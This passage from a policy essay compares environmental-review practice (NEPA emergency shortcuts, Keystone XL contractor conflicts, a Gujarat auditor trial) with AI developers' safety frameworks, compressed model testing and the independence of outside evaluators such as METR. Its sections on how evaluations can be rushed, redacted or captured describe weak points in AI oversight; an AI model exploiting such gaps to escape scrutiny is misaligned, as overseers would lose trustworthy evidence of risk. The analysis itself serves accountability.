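This is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, but its reasoning could carry over to NEPA. The ruling relies on the general ban on arbitrary decisions, which applies to every federal agency, and Interior's NEPA rule also requires a connection between the action and the emergency. A judge could reasonably ask where Interior explained how a mine operating until 2039 would control an emergency's immediate impacts.

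The fault may be easy to repair, however. Law360's *Nebraska Utility Seeks To Lift Block On Power Line Permit* reports that the utility has asked the judge to lift the block because a new government memo supplies the missing explanation. The tribe and conservation groups reply that the government has again ignored important aspects of the problem, and want a decision before construction starts, according to Law360's *Tribe, Enviros Say Utility Flouted Nebraska Power Line Block*. No ruling on the request and no appeal had been found by early December 2026. If a few new paragraphs are enough, the requirement to explain will do little more than delay an agency. But the memo has to account for the fact that planners had known about the need for this line for more than twelve years before anyone declared an emergency.

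### When Congress has defined the emergency

In a case about a coal plant, the D.C. Circuit did decide whether there was an emergency, and found none. The case did not involve an environmental assessment, but it shows that judges can do much more when a statute sets conditions. Under the Federal Power Act, the Energy Department can order a power plant to run during an emergency caused by, for example, a sudden increase in demand or a shortage of electricity or fuel.

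Consumers Energy had planned for years to close its aging J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan. State regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the plan after finding that newer sources would more than replace the plant's output, as the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) recounts. Eight days before the plant was due to close in May 2025, the Energy Department ordered it to stay open for 90 days. The department then kept renewing the order, later citing expected demand from AI data centers.

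The eight earlier emergency orders that Kranz counts between 2020 and 2024 all responded to extreme weather, lasted one to four days, and followed a request from a plant owner or grid operator. A longer series of orders kept two coal units in Virginia available from 2017 to 2019, but only until the local utility finished a new transmission line. The grid operator then told the department that it no longer needed the order. By contrast, nobody had formally requested the Campbell order, and it was hard to say what would end the emergency.

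On September 11, 2026, the court ruled unanimously that the department had exceeded its authority. Judge Pillard described the emergency power as "a narrow, last-resort backstop" (PBS News, *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open*, 2026). The court also warned that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*, 2026). In December the court rejected the department's attempt to overturn the decision (Howland, *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*, 2026).

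The department maintains that its orders prevented blackouts and probably saved hundreds of lives. Campbell supplied more than 650 megawatts every day from January 21 to February 1, 2026, during severe winter storms. That is a real benefit, although keeping the plant open had cost about $259 million by September. But the plant's usefulness that winter does not show that there was an emergency the previous May, because almost any spare power plant will be useful on some cold day.

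Interior's fast reviews fall between the Michigan and Nebraska cases. Their conditions are more specific than anything in the National Emergencies Act, but Interior wrote those conditions itself and could try to loosen them, whereas only Congress can change the Federal Power Act.

### Gas terminals and old reactors

European law lets a government exempt a specific project from assessment in exceptional cases. The government must first consider whether another form of assessment would be suitable, publish its reasons and inform the European Commission. The EU's Court of Justice explained the requirements for this exemption in a 2019 case about two old nuclear reactors at Doel in Belgium (C-411/17).

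Fearing an electricity shortage, Belgium passed a law in 2015 that kept the reactors running for ten more years, with extensive upgrades, and did not assess the environmental effects. The Court held that a threat to supply can justify an exemption only if the government shows that the threat is reasonably probable and that the project is too urgent to wait for an assessment. Belgium had not even followed the steps for claiming the exemption.

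The Court did allow a national court to keep the unlawful law in force if canceling it and switching off the reactors would create a genuine and serious threat of power cuts that nothing else could prevent, but only for as long as strictly necessary. In 2020 Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled the law but preserved its effects until the end of 2022 at the latest, which gave the government time to carry out the assessment it still had to do.

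Germany has used the exemption successfully. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and cut its gas deliveries, the German parliament passed the LNG Acceleration Act to speed up terminals for liquefied natural gas. At the sites listed in the act, authorities must skip the environmental assessment of a floating terminal or its pipeline if faster approval could make a relevant contribution to averting or overcoming a gas crisis. The first terminal, at Wilhelmshaven, opened in December 2022, about half a year after the act took effect.

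In June 2023 Germany's Federal Administrative Court rejected an environmental group's challenge to the pipeline that connects the Wilhelmshaven terminal to the gas network, and accepted the lack of an assessment. It later rejected challenges to the pipeline for another terminal, off the Baltic island of Rügen. These rulings still stand.

The German government had a much stronger case than Interior. Everyone could see that the gas had stopped, parliament had chosen the sites, and the first new supplies arrived within months. But even this emergency law allows terminals to handle liquefied natural gas until the end of 2043.

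### When a rival releases first

Several AI developers have written emergency exceptions into their safety frameworks. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic promised to consult governments first and to make its case publicly as far as possible.

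By October 2024 Anthropic had set a much lower bar for weakening its safeguards. It might do so if another developer had passed one of the danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. This could happen in ordinary competition, without the imminent catastrophe required before. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted related provisions in 2025.

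| Framework | Who decides? | What must the developer show? | When does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 (replaced in February 2026) | Anthropic | A rival has reached or will soon reach a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards; Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | No stated end |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI | A rival has developed or released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards; OpenAI's change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's | No stated end |
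| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Google DeepMind | No specific finding; its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | No stated end |

There is a good case for these provisions. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a biological weapon, a second developer's filters stop very few attackers but still block some legitimate biologists. A developer that kept costly safeguards might also lose customers to the careless rival, and with them its influence over the industry. Defenders may also need a capable model urgently. If criminals have a tool that finds flaws in software, the people who repair those flaws could be worse off waiting for a full evaluation of their own tool.

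OpenAI's version has the most protection against misuse. The company has to confirm rigorously that the rival's release has happened, announce publicly that it is adjusting its safeguards, and share information showing that they are still stronger than the rival's. These steps would give outsiders the kind of explanation the Nebraska letter lacked.

However, the comparison with a rival allows safeguards to decline across the whole industry. Suppose five developers follow OpenAI's rule and the least careful of them releases a dangerous model with hardly any safeguards. The other four may then each reduce their safeguards to just above that level. Each can plausibly claim that its change adds little to the overall risk, but nobody has to add up the four changes. A pipeline company can get approval for a large project in small pieces for the same reason.

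In 2017 the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, rejected a similar argument about coal. The Bureau of Land Management had leased about two billion tons in Wyoming, reasoning that refusing would make no real difference to emissions because other mines would supply the same amount. The court found this unsupported and contrary to basic economics. If less coal is available, the price rises and people burn less of it. Since *Seven County*, an agency may be able to leave such emissions out of its study, but if it claims that other mines would replace all the coal, it should still need evidence. Likewise, a second dangerous AI model can add to the harm done by the first, for instance by being cheaper or easier to use.

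Anthropic's newer policy, from February 2026, makes competition part of its basic commitments. It separates what the company would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and drops an earlier promise to stop if the company could not make a model safe enough. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping would not help anyone while rivals continued. If the normal rule already takes rivals into account, Anthropic no longer needs an emergency exception.

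California's SB 53 does little to limit these provisions, because a developer that uses an exception in its framework is still following the framework. The developer can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Less time for the same tests

A developer can also keep all its usual tests but allow less time for them, much as Interior has done with its studies. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. Employees told the paper that the company had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

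In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's o3 had less than a week before its planned release, while GPT-4's testers had six months. The cut is proportionally about the same as Interior's, from two years to 28 days. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. METR had about three weeks with o3 and described its evaluation as relatively short.

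OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it had tested its models thoroughly, particularly for catastrophic risks. This is partly right. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, and a developer that tests a model throughout its training already has some results before the final week. Automation helps less with uplift studies, which need volunteers, or with expert testing, which requires people to find new ways of misusing the model. A developer with only a few days will tend to favor the tests that are quickest to run.

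OpenAI did not claim an emergency in either case. The pressure came from its own launch dates, and no rule required it to give a reason for them. The EU's Code of Practice now expects companies to give evaluators adequate time, but neither SB 53 nor NEPA sets a minimum time. Interior announced its shorter timetable in advance, while outsiders learned about OpenAI's mainly because testers spoke to reporters.

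### Waivers with a written finding

The US government's rules for its agencies' use of AI also include an emergency exception. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires agencies to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing a system before use and writing an assessment of its likely impact.

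An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. A waiver could be reasonable for a system that detects cyberattacks, if a month of testing would leave a hospital network unprotected. The officer must track each waiver, reconsider it when conditions change, report it to the budget office and publish a summary.

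These requirements are stricter than the ones in the developers' frameworks, because the finding must concern one system and somebody outside the agency receives it. But the official who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants to use the system, and "unacceptable" can be interpreted broadly. A waiver also has no fixed end date. The memorandum covers only the government's own use of AI, so it places no duty on a company that wants to release a frontier model.

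The EU's AI Act contains a tighter emergency procedure for high-risk systems, such as those used in policing or critical infrastructure. Once those rules apply, a national regulator will be able to let a company supply a particular system before the required assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of human life. The permission lasts for a limited period, and the company must finish the assessment without undue delay. In an urgent case, the police may start using a system first and request permission afterwards. If the regulator refuses, the police must stop using the system immediately and discard everything it has produced. The procedure does not cover the general-purpose models that frontier developers release.

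## Assessors who depend on the party they assess

Even a full environmental study that an agency allows years for can mislead if the people writing it need to please the project's sponsor. Consultants sell these studies to companies that want approvals, and a consultant known for finding problems may get less work.

Capture here means that an assessor reaches a milder conclusion than an independent assessor would from the same evidence, because the assessor depends on the proponent for fees, future contracts or access to information. This rarely requires lying, since a consultant choosing between two defensible traffic forecasts can pick the lower one, then do the same for noise and dust.

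Fraud is a knowingly false statement, regardless of who pays for it. In 2007, campaigners in the Indian state of Maharashtra noticed that the assessment for a bauxite mine described birds living in forests of spruce and birch. The passage was copied from a study of a mine in Russia.

Few firms can assess an oil pipeline that crosses several states, and most of them learned how by working for pipeline companies. Earlier work with the proponent is a reason to check a firm's findings, but it doesn't show that the firm is captured or that its findings are wrong.

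### Who writes the study

NEPA makes the agency responsible for the study but does not require agency staff to write it. New York's state power authority wanted to build a power line, and regulators circulated the authority's study as their own draft EIS. A federal appeals court in New York objected in 1972 because the judges feared that an applicant's study would rest on "self-serving assumptions".

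From 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations required an agency to write each EIS itself or choose the contractor that wrote it. The contractor had to sign a statement that it had no "financial or other interest in the outcome of the project". Sponsors could write the shorter EAs, provided the agency checked them. Many agencies began using third-party contracts, in which the agency picks a consulting firm and directs its work while the sponsor pays the firm.

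The rules are now much looser. In 2020 the Council let sponsors write EISs too, as long as they disclosed their interest, and in 2023 Congress amended NEPA to let sponsors prepare them. The Council withdrew its regulations in 2025, which ended the government-wide disclosure requirement. A contractor now has to declare its interests only if the agency's own procedures or the contract require it. NEPA still requires the agency to supervise a sponsor who writes the study, evaluate the result independently and take responsibility for it.

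In the European Union, the developer supplies the report. The 2014 revision of the EIA Directive requires competent experts to prepare it, and the authority must have enough expertise, or access to it, to examine the report. If a public authority is also the developer, the member state must at least separate the two roles. The experts may still depend on the developer's fees, so the main protection is an official who knows enough to notice a slanted report.

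Consultants do have reasons to be honest. Agencies remember bad work, and a client can lose years if a judge rejects the study.

### Keystone XL: the first contractor

In September 2008 TransCanada applied for a presidential permit for Keystone XL, a planned pipeline from the oil sands of Alberta, Canada, to the US Gulf Coast. The pipeline needed the permit because it crossed the border, and the State Department handled the application. In October 2011 *The New York Times* reported that Cardno Entrix, the firm preparing the EIS, had described TransCanada as a "major client" in its marketing. Fourteen members of Congress asked for an investigation.

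The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Special Review of the Keystone XL Pipeline Permit Process* (2012) describes how Cardno Entrix was chosen to assess the pipeline's environmental impact. TransCanada drafted the request for proposals, the State Department revised it, and TransCanada sent it to nine firms it had selected. Four firms bid. TransCanada interviewed them and forwarded three bids in order of preference to the department, which chose TransCanada's first choice, Cardno Entrix.

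The office found no evidence of improper influence. "We don't care who TransCanada picks," one official told the reviewers, and the department's record supports this. In 2006, for an earlier TransCanada pipeline, the department chose Cardno Entrix even though the company had ranked another firm first. In 2008, however, the department noted that two of the three shortlisted bids TransCanada gave it did not follow the terms of the request. Although officials made their own choice, they had only one valid bid to choose from.

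The reviewers also examined Cardno Entrix's revenue from TransCanada projects from 2002 to 2011. Of that revenue, 99.7 percent came from four environmental reviews that federal agencies directed and TransCanada or an affiliate paid for. The other 0.3 percent came from two private projects that TransCanada bought after Cardno Entrix had started working on them. FERC, whose contracting method the State Department had copied, informally tolerates private work worth less than 1 percent of a contractor's annual revenue. The office therefore saw no conflict of interest, though it relied on revenue figures that Cardno Entrix had supplied.

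The four reviews count as government work in that calculation. This is reasonable in that TransCanada could not tell the consultants what to write. But under FERC's method the applicant decides which firms may bid, so a firm that depends on such reviews for its income has a reason to stay on good terms with pipeline companies, even if none of them ever hires it directly.

The most worrying findings concerned the department's supervision. Officials took the firm's conflict-of-interest statements "at face value", made no inquiries of their own, and never obtained from TransCanada the certificate that FERC's handbook required. At first, one person in the responsible bureau and one lawyer ran the study, with some help from a third official. Fish and Wildlife Service staff said that early consultations on endangered species were almost exclusively with Cardno Entrix, although such consultations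 normally take place between agencies. The office recommended that the department reduce the applicant's role in choosing contractors, hire someone with NEPA experience and check conflicts properly, and the department agreed.

### Keystone XL: the second contractor

President Obama rejected the first application in January 2012 because Congress had set a deadline too short for a proper review. TransCanada applied again in May with a new route, and the State Department tried out its revised procedure. It sent the request to ten firms itself, and a panel of six officials interviewed the three that bid. In July the department chose Environmental Resources Management (ERM).

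Environmental groups objected to ERM from April 2013 onward. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Keystone XL Pipeline Project Compliance Follow-up Review* (2014) answered their main points.

| Objection | The Inspector General's answer |
|---|---|
| ERM's deputy project manager had worked on TransCanada projects between 2005 and 2011 | He did so before joining ERM, and never on Keystone XL; the department's lawyers knew |
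| ERM answered "No" when asked about ties in the past three years to any business the pipeline could affect, though it had worked for more than a dozen oil-sands companies | The answer was incomplete, because it covered only current ties to TransCanada, but ERM listed its other clients elsewhere in the proposal |
| The department blacked out employees' past projects before publishing their résumés | ERM considered them confidential; the decision was "not unreasonable", though a court might disagree |
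| ERM had worked on an Alaskan pipeline project that TransCanada partly owned | Two ERM affiliates had done so, with ExxonMobil's money; the lawyers reasonably saw no conflict |
| ERM belonged to the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbied for Keystone XL | Membership in a trade association is not a conflict under the department's guidance |

ERM disclosed the first affiliate's Alaskan work in August 2012, a month after winning the contract, and said the work had ended in October 2011. In July 2013 it corrected the date to June 2012, the month it submitted its bid. The department did not publish the 2012 disclosure until January 2014, so critics spent much of 2013 accusing ERM of concealing work it had already disclosed to the government.

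The office concluded that the department had substantially followed its rules and had sometimes been stricter than the law required, for instance by asking ERM to turn down work on other pipelines. It also found that the department's lawyers had not written down their early analysis of ERM's conflicts of interest, so the reviewers had to reconstruct much of it from interviews. The office recommended clearer guidance, a fuller definition of a conflict, better records and more disclosure.

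Critics and the Inspector General were partly answering different questions. The critics asked whether a firm that earns its living from oil companies can be neutral about an oil pipeline. The Inspector General's office asked whether ERM had a conflict under the government's definition, which the office called narrow. In 1981 the Council had interpreted "financial or other interest" to cover almost any known benefit from the project. Under guidance issued in 1983, a conflict was doubtful unless the contractor had something like a guarantee of future work or an incentive clause. By that later standard, a firm can depend on an industry for its business and still have no conflict when it assesses that industry's projects.

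Neither review tested whether the contractor's findings were biased, and nobody has shown that ERM slanted them in TransCanada's favor. The most disputed conclusion in the final study was that approving the pipeline would probably make little difference to how much oil Canada extracted. Researchers with no stake in the project also disagreed about this, and in 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency asked the department to reconsider it because oil prices had collapsed. President Obama refused the permit that November despite the study.

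### Why judges rarely cancel an approval for this

A challenger who finds a real conflict of interest will probably still lose. The leading case is *Associations Working for Aurora's Residential Environment v. Colorado Department of Transportation* (Tenth Circuit, 1998), about a highway interchange near Denver. The firm that prepared the EIS expected later work on the project, but the court held that this expectation, without an enforceable contract, was not enough of a conflict to invalidate the study.

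They added that a breach of the conflict rule would not by itself invalidate the study. A court has to decide whether the breach "compromised the objectivity and integrity of the NEPA process", and it can uphold the study if the agency supervised the contractor closely enough.

The State Department Office of Inspector General collected other cases with the same outcome. In 1984 the Tenth Circuit accepted a study by a firm that would get engineering work if the project went ahead, because the city responsible for the study had controlled the final version. In 1991 the D.C. Circuit found that the Federal Aviation Administration had never obtained the required statement from a contractor with a separate contract for related work. The judges ordered the agency to obtain it and decide what to do if it revealed a conflict, but left the approval in place.

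This approach is sensible if competent officials checked the work and found it sound, because canceling a highway over who drafted the study would then delay the project without improving anyone's information. But supervision works best against gross errors. It does little about a consultant who keeps choosing the more convenient of two reasonable assumptions, because an official reviewing any one of those choices has no reason to object. Supervision also requires enough staff, and the State Department had very few supervisors for part of the Keystone XL review.

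The *Aurora* decision still stands, but the regulation it interpreted is no longer in force. A challenger today would have to argue that the agency failed in its statutory duty to supervise the sponsor and evaluate the study independently, or that the study itself was arbitrary. Both arguments are harder to win because *Seven County* requires courts to defer to agencies, though an agency that signed a sponsor's study without reading it would still be breaking the law.

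Challengers often do better by showing that an assessment is flawed than by arguing that the assessor was biased. In 2018 a federal judge in Montana overturned the Trump administration's permit for the Keystone XL pipeline, partly because the State Department had relied on outdated oil prices. He could identify that flaw without deciding whether anyone had been biased.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

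The best evidence that dependence changes findings comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial of a different arrangement.

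The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for the new arrangement and left the rest under the old one. Under the new arrangement:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant had no control over the payment.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again.
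- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter in chimney smoke. The technicians found that 59 percent actually did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which would not happen with honest measurements. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 percent less likely to report a non-compliant plant as compliant.

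The plants' average emissions then fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

The trial concerned audits of running plants, not impact assessments. A technician can measure a chimney again a few days later and compare the result with a fixed legal limit, but nobody can check a forecast of Canadian oil production until years after the decision. Some of the Gujarat auditors probably invented their readings, so their capture involved fraud, which would be harder to hide in an EIS that hostile lawyers will read. The size of the effect therefore doesn't carry over to impact assessments. The trial also tested the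 new measures as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. But it does show that the same kind of professional, using the same instruments, reports different results depending on who selects, pays and checks them.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers write most of their own assessments. Project sponsors may now do the same under NEPA, but an agency must supervise them, and no agency has to supervise AI developers in the same way. External evaluators provide some of the missing scrutiny. They depend on developers more for access than for money, because nobody can properly test an unreleased model or read internal records without the company's permission.

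The terms of that access improved during 2026. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. They saw only Anthropic's internal report. They stated that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that they had changed only minor wording and some of their methodology after its comments.

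Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced a different arrangement. Six METR employees would get nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own staff, and the company compared the METR employees to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic may require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, and two organizations that study the inner workings of models, Transluce and Goodfire.

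| Arrangement | Who selects the assessor? | Where does its money come from? | What can it see? | What may the proponent change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on Keystone XL | The State Department | TransCanada paid its bills | What the study needed, under the department's direction | Nothing directly; the department controlled the text |
| METR's review of the August 2026 risk report's misalignment section | Anthropic | Mainly donors | Anthropic's internal report | Anything, including whether to publish |
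| METR's embedded team, October 2026 | Anthropic | Mainly donors | Internal tools and systems, close to staff access | Narrow redactions; no veto |
| OpenAI's four assessors, November 2026 | OpenAI | Donors for METR and Transluce, investors for Goodfire | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | Redactions of confidential material; requests to delay publication |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, which must explain its choice | Any source that does not make the evaluator financially dependent on the developer | Enough access to do the evaluation properly | The evaluator keeps control over publishing its findings, subject to confidentiality |

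METR is more financially independent than ERM was. It has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. If it lost a developer's goodwill, it would therefore not lose a fee, but it would lose access to the developer's systems.

Some of the other evaluators have commercial ties. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, and in the same announcement named the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators. The two companies had announced a multi-year partnership in December 2025 to sell services based on Anthropic's models. Accenture would probably pass FERC's informal test, since 1 percent of its annual revenue is about $700 million. Goodfire's tie could create the opposite bias, because Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested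 in it in 2025. Like ERM's tie, these don't prove bias, but readers should know about them.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accounting rules would disqualify a financial auditor with such ties, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The point about revocation is the most serious. Friendships fall short of capture unless they change a finding, but an evaluator that a company can dismiss, unlike a bank examiner, has a lasting reason to avoid displeasing the company.

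### The redacted report

The first large assessment by METR's high-access team shows that outsiders can now learn a lot about an AI developer but can check little of it. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR used internal benchmark scores, training data and interviews to examine how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests and METR neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

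METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it said the redactions protected details that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions and tell readers which ones depended on redacted evidence, but readers have to take its word for much of the reasoning.

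A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's redacted report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". In a letter of the same date and title, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

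Trade secrets are a legitimate reason not to publish something, and here secrecy may also slow a race that worries both sides. But trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold it from someone who would read it in confidence. The State Department also redacted ERM's client list from the public version, but its Inspector General could read the full version and report on what it contained. No official outside Anthropic has a comparable right to see what METR saw.

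METR has been willing to disagree with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public report had put the speedup from AI at "not yet" a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public. In May, METR (2026) had written that it agreed with an earlier low-risk conclusion because of other evidence, and would probably have rejected it based only on the evidence Anthropic offered.

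Evaluators have also disclosed limits in some of their work. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, with ordinary outside access and a little extra information from the company. The tasks were too easy to show the limits of the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on what Anthropic had told it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access and approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR added that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted material had mattered to its conclusions.

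Independence would not solve everything. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity while working at METR, argues that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A Gujarat auditor could compare an instrument reading with a legal limit, so it was clear what counted as a false report. Two honest evaluators of an AI model can read the same evidence and reach different conclusions. This also makes it easier for a dependent evaluator to present a convenient answer as a judgment call. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

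### The European rule and its exceptions

According to Anthropic, AI companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. These evaluators may not depend on the company financially, operationally or in their management, and must reach their conclusions free of its control. California's SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators.

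The Code lets a company go without an external evaluator for a risk in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The second is when the company searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. Few organizations can do this work, so a company might search in good faith and find none, but it also decides when to start looking and what terms to offer. A month's notice before a release, or a testing window like the one OpenAI gave some testers of o3, would discourage many candidates.

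The Code's definition of independence is stricter than the American conflict rule ever was in practice, because it covers dependence on the company in general, not just an interest in one project's outcome. But the developer still chooses its evaluator, so it could meet every condition and still pick the independent evaluator whose earlier reports were mildest.

### Which of the Gujarat measures exist for AI

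Anthropic and OpenAI picked their evaluators, and no public body assigns them, randomly or otherwise. A lottery would be hard to run because only a handful of organizations are qualified and each has different skills. A company would also reasonably worry about giving an unknown team access to its trade secrets. A regulator could still approve a short list of evaluators and choose from it at random.

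AI evaluators are also not paid from a central pool. METR's reliance on donors partly serves the same purpose, because it keeps developers from controlling METR's income. But donors decide which evaluators survive, and some may own shares in AI companies. A levy on developers, distributed by someone else, would be closer to the arrangement tested in Gujarat.

Evaluators' findings are re-checked only when tests happen to overlap. Several evaluators sometimes test the same model, and government institutes do their own tests, but nobody draws a random sample of one evaluator's findings and has another team repeat the work. This would work well for many capability tests, because a second team could run the same tasks on the same version of the model. But outsiders cannot repeat the analysis in METR's November report while the evidence stays secret. Nobody pays evaluators a bonus for accuracy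 either, although accuracy can help their reputation.

The AI dispute most like the one over ERM's disclosures involved a mathematics test. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard set produced by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch then disclosed for the first time that OpenAI had paid for the set and could see most of it, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. Epoch apologized for the lack of openness. Despite the funding, it published a lower score, about 10 percent, when it tested the released o3 itself in April 2025. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computation and a different version of the problem set, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI's figure was false.

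No public evidence shows that an external evaluator has softened a finding about a frontier model to suit its developer. METR's disagreements with Anthropic and Epoch's lower score are evidence against the idea that evaluators simply say what developers want. But the evaluators chose to publish those cases, and capture would be hardest to see where everyone agreed. In Gujarat, auditors reported that 93 percent of the plants were within the particulate limit. Technicians who later went back to the chimneys found that most of the plants exceeded it, which the regulator could not have learned from the auditors' reports.

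## Assessing after the decision has been made

Even a full and accurate study by an honest, independent assessor has little influence if the decision came first. An agency or company may commit to a project before the assessment is finished, for example by signing a contract (premature commitment). Or a sponsor may build without an assessment and then ask officials to approve what it has built (retrospective clearance).

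### Why the order matters

Suppose a factory would cost $100 million, bring benefits worth $120 million and do $50 million of damage to a wetland. An official assessing the project before construction should refuse it, because it would produce a net loss of $30 million. If the company builds first, the $100 million is a sunk cost, gone whatever the official decides. Letting the factory run now yields $120 million of benefits for $50 million of damage, so the official should approve it. If construction has already done $30 million of that damage and it is irreparable, refusal would prevent only the other $20 million, so the case for approval is even stronger.

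Even when the official is impartial and careful, as in this example, a developer who expects a refusal gains by building first, unless officials are willing to close factories that have become worth keeping. Real officials may also count the money already spent, though they shouldn't, which would help the developer further.

The Supreme Court of India's *Vanashakti v. Union of India* (2026) compares early and late assessments under two Indian procedures, but its main points apply almost anywhere.

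| | Before construction | After construction |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Another site, technology or layout is still possible | The project stands where the developer built it |
| Public comments | Objections can change or stop the project | A hearing is optional, and at best a "post-mortem" |
| Starting point | An undisturbed site | A site that construction has already changed |
| What the study measures | Likely damage | Damage already done |

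A late study can still lead to better filters or a payment for repairs, but it can do very little about the project's location, which often determines how much harm the project does.

### The whaling contract

In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), the Ninth Circuit decided whether the federal government had waited too long to study the effects of proposed whaling by the Makah, a tribe on the coast of Washington State. The Makah have a 1,500-year tradition of hunting whales, and an 1855 treaty protects their right to hunt them. They stopped in the 1920s because commercial whalers had nearly wiped out the gray whale. After the whales recovered, the tribe asked the government to get it a quota from the International Whaling Commission.

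In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed a contract with the tribe, promising to propose a quota and help manage the hunt. It made its first proposal that June but withdrew it for lack of votes. NOAA agreed to write an EA only in July 1997, after a lawyer for the hunt's opponents complained, and published a draft 28 days later. On October 13 it signed a second contract with the tribe. The final EA, which found no significant impact, followed on October 17, one day before the Commission's meeting.

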